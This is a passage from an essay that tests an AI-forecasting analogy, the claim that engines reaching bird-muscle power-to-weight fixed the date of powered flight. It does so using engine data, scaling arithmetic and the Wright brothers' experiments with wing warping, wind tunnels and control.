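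But the front elevator would then have had to balance the extra weight, and Culick thinks it was probably already too small to balance the machine without stalling (losing lift because it meets the air too steeply). Ballast in the nose would also have done little about the turn. And the inventor would have had to know that the weight belonged in the nose, which people at the time could discover only by trial and error. So Kokotajlo can fairly say that power makes some control problems easier to solve, but the help is modest and comes only after the inventor has worked out what is wrong.

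### Why bigger flyers need more power per kilogram

The same lift equation shows what happens when somebody copies a bird at a larger size. Suppose that every length grows by a factor k while the shape and materials stay the same. Wing area grows as k² and mass as k³, so area grows only as m to the power 2/3. Each square metre of wing then has to carry more weight, in proportion to m to the power 1/3. Since the weight that a square metre can carry rises with the square of speed,

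v ∝ m^(1/6)

Dividing the power formula by mass gives P/m = g·v/((L/D)·η). If L/D and η don't change with size, power per kilogram is proportional to speed, so it also grows as m^(1/6), and total power grows as m^(7/6).

The Flyer weighed 340 times as much as a one-kilogram bird, and the sixth root of 340 is about 2.6. A bird enlarged to the Flyer's weight would have to fly 2.6 times as fast as the original and use 2.6 times as much power per kilogram of body weight. If muscle made up the same share of its body, each kilogram of muscle would have to produce 2.6 times as much power. This helps explain why the heaviest flying birds weigh less than about 20 kilograms. The rule slightly overstates the power needed, because larger wings tend to have a somewhat better L/D.

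The rule also limits how well birds can bound the power that flight needs, because a pigeon enlarged to carry a person would need more power per kilogram than an ordinary pigeon. Even a thousandfold increase in weight raises the power needed per kilogram only about threefold, and forecasters of flight could have calculated this correction because the exponent follows from mechanics. Cotra's exponent for how much data a larger model needs, by contrast, comes from experiments on existing networks, and no theory as well established as mechanics supports it.

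A flying machine doesn't need a bird's proportions, however. The Wrights' Flyer had a very large wing for its weight, carrying only 1.47 pounds per square foot (7.2 kilograms per square metre), according to Culick. A one-kilogram bird with the Flyer's proportions would have about a square metre of wing, several times as much as any real bird of that weight. The large wing let the Flyer fly slowly, so a 12-horsepower engine was powerful enough.

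### Why muscle parity is not a physical threshold

Muscle parity concerns the engine's own mass. If the engine makes up a fraction f of the loaded machine, its power-to-weight ratio has to be at least

r = g·v / ((L/D)·η·f)

For the Flyer, f was 0.27, which gives about 90 watts per kilogram, as in the table. The power of bird muscle doesn't appear in this formula. The designer at least partly controls everything on the right-hand side except gravity, so the ratio at which flight becomes possible varies between designs.

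An inventor with a poor engine could, for example, fit a bigger one. Engine power grows in proportion to engine mass, while the power needed to fly grows as total mass to the power 1.5. With the Flyer's wing, frame and pilot, the lowest engine power-to-mass ratio that works on paper is about 53 watts per kilogram, roughly half of what the Wrights' engine achieved. At that ratio, the engine would make up two-thirds of the total mass, and the machine would weigh about 750 kilograms and fly at 44 miles per hour. In practice the frame would have needed strengthening to carry half a tonne of engine, so the true minimum was higher. With the wing and propeller in the bottom row of the table, the same calculation gives about 140 watts per kilogram.

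Engines may still have matched muscle around the time aeroplanes appeared. If they did, inventors' wings, propellers and materials happened to be good enough by then to fly with an engine of that quality. A forecaster would have needed some reason to expect this.

### Flying on human muscle

Human-powered aircraft are the clearest test because their engine, the human body, never improved. A cyclist in the 1970s had much the same legs as a fit person in Leonardo's day, so any progress had to come from the rest of the machine.

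The American aeronautical engineer Paul MacCready designed the two aircraft that made the breakthrough. According to the Museum of Flight's *MacCready Gossamer Albatross II*, his Gossamer Condor won the first Kremer Prize in 1977 by flying a closed circuit, which required its pilot, Bryan Allen, to turn it as well as keep it in the air. MacCready used what he had learned in a second machine, the Gossamer Albatross, which Allen pedalled across the English Channel on 12 June 1979.

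This Day in Aviation gives the Albatross an empty weight of 70 pounds (32 kilograms), a loaded weight of 215 pounds (97.5 kilograms) and a top speed of 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second). Allen's power output is less certain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross* (2020) cites a claim that the craft needed at least 300 watts, but treats his average output as unknown. Taking 300 watts at top speed, the power formula gives

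(L/D)·η = 97.5 × 9.81 × 6.7 / 300 ≈ 21

If the propeller was 85% efficient, L/D was about 25. If the aircraft cruised more slowly on the same power, L/D would be lower, perhaps 20. Both figures are more than twice the Flyer's 8.3.

The Albatross therefore needed about 3 watts for each kilogram of its loaded weight, against 24 for the Flyer. By the 1/6-power rule, its lower weight would reduce the power needed per kilogram by only about a fifth. Most of the eightfold difference comes from its design. It flew at half the speed, and its wings and propeller together were about four times as effective.

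Allen and whatever he carried weighed about 66 kilograms, two-thirds of the total. As an engine, he delivered about 4.5 watts per kilogram, less than a twentieth of what the Wrights' engine delivered. Muscle parity, however, refers to muscle alone. If a quarter of his weight was working leg muscle, that muscle delivered less than 20 watts per kilogram, still well below the 53 that the Flyer's design would have needed even with the largest useful engine.

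In terms of Yudkowsky's inequality, the power a human could supply (C) had stayed the same for centuries, and people flew under their own power once the required power (R) had fallen far enough. A graph of human strength would not have helped anyone predict the date.

Much of that fall came from materials. The Albatross had a frame of carbon-fibre tubes, with polystyrene foam, Kevlar and wire bracing, and was covered in Mylar, a thin plastic film. These materials let MacCready build an aircraft with a wingspan of 94 feet (29 metres), more than twice the Flyer's, and less than an eighth of the Flyer's empty weight. A longer wing reduces drag because it acts on more air and can push it down more gently. The Wrights could not have bought carbon fibre or Mylar, so they could not have built this aircraft even with better knowledge of aerodynamics.

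NASA tested the backup craft with a small electric motor in 1980, and it needed so little power that solar cells looked like a feasible source, according to NASA's *Gossamer Albatross*. But MacCready had sacrificed speed and strength to reduce the power needed. Allen took 2 hours and 49 minutes to fly the 35.7 kilometres across the Channel, averaging about half the aircraft's top speed over the ground. Flying into the 27-mile-per-hour wind at Kitty Hawk on the morning of the Wrights' first flight, the Albatross would have been blown backwards.

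## The engine record: did flight arrive at muscle parity?

The power formula gives no dates, so showing that aeroplanes arrived at muscle parity requires comparing the power-to-weight ratio of engines in each period with that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo tried to make this comparison, and his claim about timing depends on the result.

### Kokotajlo's graph

Kokotajlo's graph plots the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines by date, with a bar across it for bird muscle. He started with a hunch that this ratio was the key variable. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect data on more engines and draw the graph. Kokotajlo counts the match between muscle parity and the first aeroplanes as a successful prediction because he began the argument before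 he had any data. He deserves some credit for that, but he already knew that the Wrights' engine, the most important one, fitted his hunch when Nanjajjar began work.

Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar concentrated on engines from before 1910 and could not find the power or weight of many he had heard about. Kokotajlo thinks the sample is representative anyway, because somebody would probably have remarked on an engine far better than its contemporaries. For many of the steam engines, the weight is that of a whole locomotive. He guesses that the engine itself made up half of that weight, in which case those points should be about twice as high. The two best steam engines need no correction. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species, but he says the graph would look basically the same if typical bird muscle were twice or half as powerful.

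It might look the same, but the date at which engines cross the bar could move by decades.

### How powerful is bird muscle?

The pectoralis, the large breast muscle that pulls the wing down, supplies most of the power for flapping flight. That power is hard to measure in a flying bird. Researchers can track how much the muscle shortens, but they usually have to infer its force from strain in the bone it pulls on, and the direction of the pull changes during the stroke.

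In *Small deviations in kinematics and body form dictate muscle performances*, Deetjen, Chin and colleagues (2024) directly measured the forces that four ringneck doves exerted on the air, filmed the shape of their wings in three dimensions, and calculated the power their muscles must have supplied during the second wingbeat after take-off. Averaged over the stroke, that power was 206 watts per kilogram of pectoralis if the muscle only has to drive the downstroke, and 256 if it also stretches a tendon that then powers the upstroke.

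The highest muscle power on record comes from the blue-breasted quail, which takes off explosively to escape danger. Askew (2023), in *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output*, gives about 400 watts per kilogram averaged over a wingbeat and 1,200 at its peak. Doves and cockatiels, which can fly for hours, have a maximum output 60% below the estimate for pheasant-like birds, according to Innovations Report's *Multiple Factors Affect Flight Power Curves Among Species*. If that estimate is close to Askew's 400, their maximum is about 160 watts per kilogram.

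Cruising takes even less power. A bird that flies at 12 metres per second with an effective lift-to-drag ratio of 6 needs about 20 watts per kilogram of body weight. If flight muscle makes up a fifth of its body, each kilogram of muscle has to deliver about 100 watts. These are round numbers for an imaginary bird, but they give a rough idea of sustained output. Depending on the species and the effort, the threshold for muscle parity could be anywhere from 100 to 400 watts per kilogram of muscle, excluding the instantaneous peak.

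A bird's size also affects its muscle power. Askew finds that the most powerful muscles contract 15 to 25 times a second, and the quail beats its wings 23 times a second. Large birds flap much more slowly, and below 15 beats a second the rate limits their power. A bird as heavy as the Flyer would therefore probably have less power per kilogram than a quail, even though it would need more. So no real bird gives the right figure for a machine that carries a person.

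### Engines from Stringfellow to the Gnome

The table lists the engines that matter most to the argument. The National Air and Space Museum's *Stringfellow Steam Engine* gives the figures for John Stringfellow's engine, which won a £100 prize in 1868 as the lightest for its power. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) gives those for the engine Charles Manly built for Langley. For the Wrights' engine, the table uses the usual figure of 12 horsepower and the range of weights in Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. The other figures are commonly quoted, and those for Ader and Maxim rest largely on the inventors' own claims.

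| Engine | Power (hp) | Weight (kg) | What the weight includes | Watts per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow, steam, 1868 | 1 | 5.9 | Prize engine, probably with boiler | 130 |
| Ader, steam, 1890 | 20 | 51 | Engine; probably not the whole steam plant | 290 |
| Maxim, steam, 1894 | 360 | 290 | Two engines without boiler | 930 |
| Maxim, steam, 1894 | 360 | about 820 | Engines, boiler and water | 330 |
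| Langley's model, steam, 1896 | about 1 | about 3.2 | Engine, boiler and burner | 230 |
| Manly, petrol, 1901–03 | 52.4 | 56 | Bare engine | 690 |
| Manly, petrol, 1901–03 | 52.4 | 94 | Flywheels, ignition, tanks, radiator and cooling water as well | 420 |
| Wright, petrol, 1903 | 12 | 64–82 | Engine; sources differ on accessories | 110–140 |
| Antoinette, petrol, 1906 | 50 | 95 | Engine with cooling water | 390 |
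| Gnome, petrol, 1909 | 50 | 75 | Air-cooled engine | 500 |

What people count as the engine changes the answer a good deal. Manly's detailed weights show the same engine at either 690 or 420 watts per kilogram. The flywheels are a good example of the difficulty. The engine ran smoothly without them, but its uneven pull twisted the shafts that drove the propellers, and flywheels weighed less than stronger shafts would have. For a comparison with muscle, the bare engine is arguably the fairer figure, since a kilogram of pectoralis doesn't include the heart, lungs and fat that keep it working. For deciding whether a machine will fly, everything on board counts. (The 91 kilograms in the earlier power calculation is a common figure for the Wrights' engine ready to run.)

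The timing claim has a problem on either basis. If the threshold is 100 watts per kilogram, engines passed it by 1868, at least on a very small scale. If it is 200, Ader's engine probably passed it in 1890, and Maxim's certainly did in 1894 if his figures are right. Maxim's bare engines passed even 400, and Manly's complete power plant did so at the end of 1901. Muscle parity therefore came between two and thirty-five years before the first flight, depending largely on which bird is used for comparison.

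The Wrights' engine had one of the lowest power-to-weight ratios in the table. It delivered about as much power per kilogram as Stringfellow's, and about half as much as the pectoralis of a dove at take-off. Kokotajlo was right that it was close to bird muscle, to within a factor of a few. But the Wrights flew with an engine at the bottom of the muscle range, while several people with engines near the top did not, so the power-to-weight ratio can't have been what separated success from failure.

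Kokotajlo adds in a note that human muscle is about a tenth as powerful as bird muscle, so the engines of the first aeroplanes were possibly the first to be substantially better than a person pedalling or flapping. The table doesn't support this. Even a tenth of the quail's 400 watts per kilogram is only 40, and engines had already exceeded that by Stringfellow's time.

### What happened to Ader, Maxim and Langley

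Clément Ader, a French electrical engineer, built the *Éole*, a bat-winged monoplane with a steam engine he had designed himself. On 9 October 1890 it left the ground near Paris and travelled about 50 metres at a height of about 20 centimetres. Loaded, it weighed about 300 kilograms, less than the Flyer, and it had 20 horsepower to the Flyer's 12. Ader could shift the wings with hand cranks, but the machine had no elevator, and he sat behind the boiler with a poor view ahead. The French army paid for a larger machine with two engines. In October 1897 a gust swung it off its circular track during a trial and wrecked it, and the army stopped paying. Ader later claimed to have flown 300 metres that day, but the official report doesn't support his claim.

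Hiram Maxim built a far larger machine, a biplane that weighed about 3,600 kilograms with its crew. He wanted to measure lift before risking free flight, so he ran it on rails in a park in Kent, with a second set above to stop it from rising. On 31 July 1894 it lifted hard enough to break a guard rail and floated clear for a moment, and Maxim shut off the steam. The loaded machine had about 74 watts per kilogram, nearly three times the Flyer's 26. Under the scaling rule, a machine that heavy would need about one and a half times the Flyer's figure, so Maxim had plenty of power to spare. But he had never practised on gliders, and he planned to steer by running one propeller faster than the other. He built no successful aeroplane from the design.

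In the part of the *Memoir* he wrote, Langley says that this kind of test, in which a machine presses up against an overhead track, is no proof of real flight, because the track keeps the machine level and pointing in the right direction.

Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had announced in 1891 that a 500-gram plane could fly at 20 metres per second on a two-hundredth of a horsepower. That implies an L/D of about 26, three times the Flyer's, so he was much too optimistic about power. But he said at the time that flight also depended on keeping level and on taking off and landing safely, which belonged to an unexplored art he called "Aerodromics". His steam models flew well in 1896, one of them for more than 1,400 metres. They didn't need a pilot because he had built them to right themselves.

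Langley contracted with Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, for the full-size version's engine. According to Google Arts & Culture, Balzer's 1899 engine produced 8 horsepower and ran for only a few minutes at a time. Manly rebuilt it as a water-cooled, five-cylinder radial engine, which had the best power-to-weight ratio of any engine in the world until 1906. The finished engine produced more than twice the 24 horsepower that Manly had at first expected to send to the two propellers, and in 1904 it ran at full load for ten hours three times. Langley's Aerodrome had about four times as much power per kilogram of loaded weight as the Flyer.

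On 7 October 1903, a catapult on the roof of a houseboat launched Langley's Aerodrome over the Potomac with Manly on board, and it fell straight into the river. In a second attempt on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, it broke up as it left the launching track, and Manly nearly drowned.

Writers disagree about the cause of the crashes, but none of them blames the engine. Manly's preface to the *Memoir* refers to "accidents in launching". *Note 28*, from a technical history of racing engines, attributes both crashes to structural weakness, though it wrongly describes the launches as unpiloted. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* likewise says that the wings were too elastic. It also describes a 1914 trial in which the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss tested the Aerodrome on water, with Langley's hollow ribs replaced by solid laminated ones. By then the engine produced only about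 35 horsepower, two-thirds of its original power, yet the machine made short hops. Curtiss had also reshaped the propellers, and he wanted the machine to fly because he was fighting the Wrights over their patent. His result is still good evidence that the Aerodrome had more than enough power in 1903.

Stronger wings might have got Manly into the air, but he would have had no effective way to correct a roll. The machine relied on its shape to stay level. Manly trusted this design so much that he devised a crank for restarting the engine in mid-air, but the design was not tested in flight in 1903.

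### Whether engines fixed the decade

Kokotajlo argues that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, and that insight determined only who achieved it first. If so, someone else would have flown soon after 1903 even if the Wrights had never worked on flight.

The outliers weaken this claim less if it is about ordinary engines rather than the best ones. In 1890 a would-be aviator had to be, or employ, an exceptional engine designer, but by 1902 this was no longer true. *Note 28* gives the Panhard racing car of that year 70 horsepower at 0.22 horsepower per kilogram, or about 160 watts per kilogram, which is more power per kilogram than the Wrights achieved. Hobbs quotes a September 1901 lecture in which Wilbur Wright said that several builders had already made motors with half the weight per horsepower that a flying machine would require. The brothers left the engine until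 last. When their letters to manufacturers produced nothing suitable, they and their mechanic Charles Taylor built one in about two months, aiming for 8 horsepower and getting about 12. The bicycle business that paid for all this brought in at most $3,000 a year.

Petrol engines also avoided a problem that power-to-weight figures don't show. A steam plant has to carry water as well as fuel, or else a heavy condenser to recover the water, so a longer flight means a heavier load at takeoff. Ader's steam engine might have been good enough for a first hop, but it was a poor basis for a useful aircraft.

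This is a decent argument that engines affected when powered flight arrived. But the Flyer's design set the threshold that ordinary engines had to reach, 90 watts per kilogram, so the argument isn't about muscle.

Cause and effect are also hard to infer from the graph. Stringfellow, Ader, Maxim, Langley and the Wrights all had light engines because they wanted to fly and set out to get them. Manly's engine exists because Langley ordered an aeroplane. Demand grew after 1903. Hobbs gives the Wrights' engines 15 to 21 horsepower in 1904–05 and 28 to 42 in 1908–11, at almost the same weight as before, so within about five years of the first flight their best engines delivered around three times as much power per kilogram. Part of the curve's rise therefore came from people trying to fly, and some of it from their success. A forecaster in 1880 who extended the trend for locomotives and ships would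 have missed these gains. AI compute raises a similar question, since developers' spending depends partly on how promising AI already looks.

How far engines explain the date of the first flight depends on why nobody flew between 1890 and 1903. Shorty allowed a few years for working out the details, but if Ader's figures are roughly right, it took thirteen. That is short compared with the centuries during which people had wanted to fly, and few capable people were working on the problem. Langley recalled that in the 1880s the subject was generally thought fit for charlatans, which presumably kept many good engineers away. A larger effort might have found a means of control sooner. If so, the date depended on how many people were trying, which the graph doesn't show either.

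### How quickly others flew

The years after 1903 are a rough test, because by then other inventors could get good engines. The Wrights kept improving their machine in Ohio, and in October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles (39 kilometres) in circles over a field. Nobody else came close for some time. Hobbs writes that for the first few years the Wrights had the only engines in continuous use in flight.

In France, Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian airship pilot, tried his box-kite biplane in the summer of 1906 with a 24-horsepower Antoinette engine, which was too weak. With a 50-horsepower one he flew 60 metres in October and 220 metres in November. A clumsy design worked once its builder fitted a stronger engine, just as Kokotajlo's argument predicts. In August 1907 Louis Blériot flew nearly 500 feet (150 metres) in a machine that, according to Langley and Manly, had essentially the Aerodrome's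 design. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in a Voisin biplane, again with an Antoinette.

Other people left the ground within three years of the Wrights' first flight and flew a circle within a little over four. On the face of it, the Wrights brought flight forward by less than a decade, and Kokotajlo is right about what would have happened without them.

The French had, however, already learned something from the Wrights. Octave Chanute, an American engineer and a friend of theirs, described their gliders to the Aéro-Club in Paris in April 1903, and several Frenchmen built rough copies. They mostly left out the roll control or did not understand it. Farman skidded around his circuit using the rudder, keeping the wings as level as he could. When Wilbur flew near Le Mans in August 1908, banking steeply and turning at will, French pilots saw at once how far behind they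 were, and effective roll control soon became normal in Europe. The Antoinette engine therefore contributed a good deal to the hops of 1906 and 1907, and the Wrights contributed something to them and considerably more to practical aeroplanes.

The Antoinette's power-to-weight ratio doesn't explain why success came in 1906 either. It was only modestly better than that of Maxim's complete steam plant of 1894. By 1906 inventors also had a decade of gliding experience to draw on, an engine they could buy, and news that somebody in America had probably flown. The most defensible version of Kokotajlo's claim is that inadequate engines ruled out piloted aeroplanes for most of the nineteenth century, and that better engines made them fairly easy to get off the ground by about 1906. Engines explain little about what happened between 1890 and 1906.

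Historians could better judge whether the date of powered flight depended more on engines or on insight by looking at what each builder changed between his last failure and his first success. Santos-Dumont changed the engine before his first hops. If most of the others did the same, particularly those who had not heard Chanute or read reports of his lecture, then engines determined the date and the Wrights were merely early. If builders with strong engines kept crashing until they copied the Wrights' controls, the date depended much more on insight. It would be especially useful to know how long builders without such help took to fly a controlled turn, but by 1908 few of them were left.

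A more direct experiment would be to fit a reproduction of the Flyer with a motor limited to the power and weight of Ader's steam plant. By the power formula, it should fly even if the complete plant weighed twice the 51 kilograms usually quoted, because the Flyer would then need 11 or 12 horsepower, well below the motor's 20. On that calculation, someone with the Wrights' knowledge could have flown in 1890.

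## The Wright papers: what was learned, and from where

Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers after two seasons of gliding, is the fullest early account of what the brothers thought they had to learn. He divided the difficulties of flight into building the wings, supplying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought inventors had largely dealt with wings and power. He cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, which had lifted itself and failed only because nobody could balance and steer it. Once somebody solved that problem, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance."

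He was right about control but too optimistic about wings. Within weeks the brothers began a long series of measurements of wing shapes. In a 1919 letter published by the Shapell manuscript collection, Orville wrote that this laboratory work was what really made their first powered machine possible.

Chanute, who introduced the lecture, said that engineers who looked into flight used to give up because no motor was light enough. In fifteen years the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10, or from about 27 to 160 watts per kilogram. His account partly supports Kokotajlo, since it suggests that heavy engines had kept competent people away from the subject. But Chanute also thought that inventors had to solve stability before they fitted a motor.

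Wilbur illustrated the problem of balance with a sheet of paper, which darts about and turns over as it falls. The air's force on a wing acts as if through a single point, the centre of pressure, which moves whenever the wind or the wing's angle changes. The pilot has to keep it in line with the machine's centre of gravity. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, did this by swinging his body beneath the wings. He made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, but Wilbur estimated that they totalled only five hours.

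In his first letter to Chanute, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur concluded that flight chiefly needed "skill rather than machinery." He thought buzzards' ability to soar for long periods without flapping showed that skill was valuable and motors were partly unnecessary. He added that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to equal nature's machinery. Shorty, in Kokotajlo's dialogue, also looks at birds but picks engine power as the key variable, which is close to the opposite of Wilbur's conclusion. Observing birds therefore isn't enough by itself to identify which variable to watch.

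### Wing warping and what the buzzards did

Shifting the pilot's weight was slow and worked only on small machines. Lilienthal's glider had 151 square feet of wing and Chanute's had 143. The brothers steered by changing the shape of the wings instead, and in 1901 they flew a glider with 308 square feet, about twice what anyone else had considered safe.

Wing warping means twisting the wings so that one tip meets the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper side lifts more, so the machine rolls. In the 1900 letter Wilbur told Chanute that buzzards recover from gusts this way, by twisting the rear edge of one wingtip up and the other down. The bird becomes "an animated windmill", he wrote, and turns about a line from head to tail.

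The mechanism came from a glider that Chanute and his assistants had flown in 1896. It had two wings, one above the other, braced with posts and diagonal wires like a railway bridge. Wilbur removed the bracing that stopped the upper wing from moving forwards or backwards. If the pilot pulled one end of the upper wing forwards and the other back, the whole box twisted but stayed stiff along its length. Wilbur suggested that Chanute try it with a square cardboard tube. When the brothers flew their first full-size glider as a kite in 1900, they found the twisting much more effective than shifting the operator's body.

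Orville later played down what they had learned from birds. He compared studying birds to "learning the secret of magic from a magician", because people who already know the trick notice things they would otherwise miss. *Orville Wright*, an online collection of his sayings, traces the remark to *Birds in Our Lives*, a 1966 book. Orville died in 1948, so this evidence is second-hand. Wise Quotes' *Orville Wright Quotes* also quotes him as saying he could not think of anything the brothers first learned from watching birds, but gives no source.

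Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it while doing the work, but it doesn't contradict Orville. The brothers had already tested wing warping on a small kite in the summer of 1899, nearly a year before Wilbur wrote to Chanute about buzzards, and Wilbur doesn't say in the letter whether he noticed the birds' wingtips before or after he thought of warping the wings. *An Inkling of an Idea*, from an online museum of the Wrights' work, puts the birds first. In that account, Wilbur watched a pigeon make turns that seemed too quick for it to be shifting its weight, and inferred that it was using its wings. Ornithologists of the time disagreed about whether birds turned by shifting their weight or by using their wings. People had watched birds for centuries without settling the question, which is roughly what Orville's comparison would lead us to expect.

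Birds therefore deserve some credit for wing warping, probably as a source of the idea and at least as evidence that it could work. But studying birds didn't help the Wrights work out how to twist a wing of cloth and spruce without breaking it.

Wilbur also used birds to judge a rival method of balancing. Many designers, including Langley, set the wings in a shallow V, called a dihedral, so that a machine that tipped would tend to level itself. In *Observations on Soaring*, notes he made at Kitty Hawk in about September 1900, Wilbur wrote that the dihedral helps only in still air and worsens the effect of side gusts. He added that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than eagles and hawks, which hold them level. The brothers' published accounts, reissued in 2008 as *The Early History of the Airplane*, also discuss the dihedral's defects, and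 the Flyer's wings drooped slightly instead. The dihedral's weakness in wind may be the most useful thing birds taught the brothers, but Wilbur states the general rule before he mentions the birds, so he may have known what to look for here too.

### The elevator and the rudder

The brothers abandoned birds as a model for pitch control. They put a small movable surface, the elevator, in front of the wings and left off the tail. On the first day of gliding in 1901, their glider twice rose until it lost all headway. Lilienthal's gliders had tended to dive into the ground in that situation. The Wrights' glider sank level and landed undamaged both times, which Wilbur credited to the front elevator.

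Wilbur ended the 1901 lecture by wrongly saying that designers could safely leave off all tails, including vertical ones. When the pilot warps the wings, the side that gains lift also gains drag, so it falls back and the nose swings away from the intended turn. For 1902 the brothers added two fixed vertical fins behind the wings. The fins helped in most turns, but sometimes the glider slid sideways towards its lower wing, and the air striking the fins from the side swung the glider round until that wing hit the sand.

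Orville suggested replacing the fins with a movable rudder, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the warping wires, so the pilot worked both by moving his hips in a cradle. The linked rudder cancelled the unwanted swing, and the machine turned properly. No bird has an upright fin, so the brothers couldn't have copied this part of their control system. They found it by crashing the glider, working out why and altering it. In 1905 they separated the two controls again because pilots sometimes needed one without the other.

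### Fixed wings, curved wings and the missing lift

The general layout of the machine was a century old. In 1799 George Cayley, an English baronet, engraved a silver disc with a design that had a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust, and he developed the idea in papers of 1809–10. Separating lift from thrust lets a designer improve the wing without changing the propulsion, and it allowed the Wrights to practise on gliders for three years. In an 1899 letter that appears in *Information, Please*, Wilbur told the Smithsonian that as a boy he had built flying toys modelled on the machines of Cayley and the French inventor Alphonse Pénaud. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history, also begins the story of the Wrights with Cayley's papers. Cayley's layout is the best support in the record for the textbook view that people flew once they stopped imitating birds, although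 soaring birds also hold their wings still.

The brothers took the curved wing from Lilienthal. The title of his book, *Bird Flight as the Basis of Aviation*, describes his method accurately. He studied birds' wings and then measured the forces on curved surfaces. On a flat plate, the air pushes at right angles to the surface. Lilienthal found that on a curved one the force tilts further forwards, giving more lift and less drag. Other investigators doubted this, so the Wrights checked it in 1901 by flying their empty glider in the wind with its wings at 13° and measuring its pull. Their scales read about 23 pounds, including the drag of the frame. A flat plate carrying the same 108 pounds would have pulled with more than 24 pounds even without the frame, so Lilienthal was right. The curved wing owes much to birds, but it reached the Wrights through another engineer's measurements.

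They were less lucky with his numbers. Designers of the time calculated lift as

L = k·S·V²·C

where S is the wing's area in square feet, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, and k, the Smeaton coefficient, is the pressure in pounds that a one-mile-per-hour wind exerts on a square foot of flat plate facing it. C is the lift of a curved wing as a fraction of that pressure, which Lilienthal had tabulated for each angle. The accepted value of k was 0.005, after John Smeaton, an English engineer of the eighteenth century who had studied windmills.

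The 1900 glider, with 165 square feet of wing, should have carried a man at an angle of 3° in a wind of about 21 miles per hour. In practice it took 25 miles per hour and an angle of nearly 20°. The brothers had hoped to practise for hours at the end of a rope, and they went home with about two minutes of gliding. They built the 1901 glider almost twice as large and gave it Lilienthal's deeper curve. With 308 square feet, a 17-mile-per-hour wind and his value of 0.545 for 3°, the formula gives

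0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

which was just enough for the glider and its pilot, at 240 pounds. But the wind would not even lift the empty glider, which weighed 100. Wilbur put the lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

The new curve also caused trouble with balance. Each time the glider dived into the sand, Wilbur moved further back, until he lay nearly a foot behind his calculated position. The brothers had assumed that the centre of pressure moves forwards as a wing's angle to the wind gets smaller, as it does on a flat plate. Two assistants had warned them that on a curved wing the movement might reverse. The brothers tested this by flying the upper wing alone as a kite. It pulled upwards in light winds but downwards in strong ones, when it flew at a small angle, so the centre of pressure had moved behind the centre of gravity. They flattened the curve by tying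 down the ribs and were soon making glides of more than 360 feet.

In the lecture Wilbur offered several explanations for the missing lift. The instrument that measured the wind read nearly 15% too high. Smeaton's coefficient was too high by at least 20%. Lilienthal's figure for 3° was nearly 50% too high by the brothers' own early tests, and two wings stacked together lifted somewhat less than the same area in a single wing. Their later value for the coefficient was close to 0.0033, according to NASA, which is two-thirds of the accepted one. The corrections for the coefficient, the wind and Lilienthal's figure multiply to

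0.66 × (1/1.15)² × (1/1.5) ≈ 0.33

which is the third that Wilbur reported. The agreement is partly luck, because his estimates were provisional and the calculation leaves out the loss from stacking, but it shows how several moderate errors could produce such a large shortfall.

### The wind tunnel

The brothers spent the last months of 1901 testing model wings at home in Dayton. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* describes their wind tunnel as an open-ended wooden box, 6 feet long and 16 inches square inside, with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles per hour. According to The Franklin Institute, which keeps the originals, they made the balances for measuring the forces from old hacksaw blades, bicycle spokes and scrap metal.

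The lift balance avoided the errors that had misled the Wrights outdoors. It set the lift on a model wing against the air's push on small flat plates facing the same wind, and a pointer showed the angle at which the two forces balanced. Both forces grow with the square of the wind's speed, so their ratio stays the same when the fan's speed changes. The brothers could therefore read C from the pointer without knowing the wind speed or Smeaton's coefficient. A second balance gave the ratio of drag to lift.

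Accounts differ on how many wing shapes the Wrights tried. Orville Wright's *The Beginning of Human Flight* (1916) gives more than one hundred, with tabulated results for about fifty, while the National Park Service puts the number at more than 200. The figures probably differ partly because some include quick trials. For the formal tests, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models and NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models* gives about 30.

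The brothers cut their model wings from thin sheet steel and, in most of them, changed one feature at a time. Three models, for example, had the same area and outline but curves of 1 in 12, 1 in 16 and 1 in 20. Others varied the ratio of the wing's length to its width. Long, narrow wings did much better, and the brothers raised the ratio from about three in the 1901 glider to more than six in the 1902 glider.

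They also tested two models with what the brothers called a "bird wing" section, thicker near the front edge. Wilbur told Chanute that he had based the 1902 wing on the average performance of three models, one with the curve of a circle, one with the curve of a parabola, and one with a bird wing section. It is hard to call this work unrelated to birds, but the brothers judged the bird-like section by its results on the balances, just as they judged the geometric shapes.

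The tests largely supported Lilienthal's data. Orville wrote in 1916 that the old tables were so wrong as to be useless for design, but the Commission holds that Lilienthal's proved largely correct. NASA explains the difference. When the brothers tested a copy of Lilienthal's wing, his data were accurate within the limits of his instruments, but they had used his table for a curved wing of a different shape, to which it didn't apply. Biological anchors carry a similar risk, because a quantity measured correctly on one design may be wrong for another.

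### The propeller as a rotating wing

The brothers had hoped to borrow their propeller theory from shipbuilders, but marine engineers mostly worked by trial and error. Orville recalled that nobody had published data on air propellers. So the brothers worked out their own theory, in which a propeller blade is a wing that travels in a spiral instead of a straight line.

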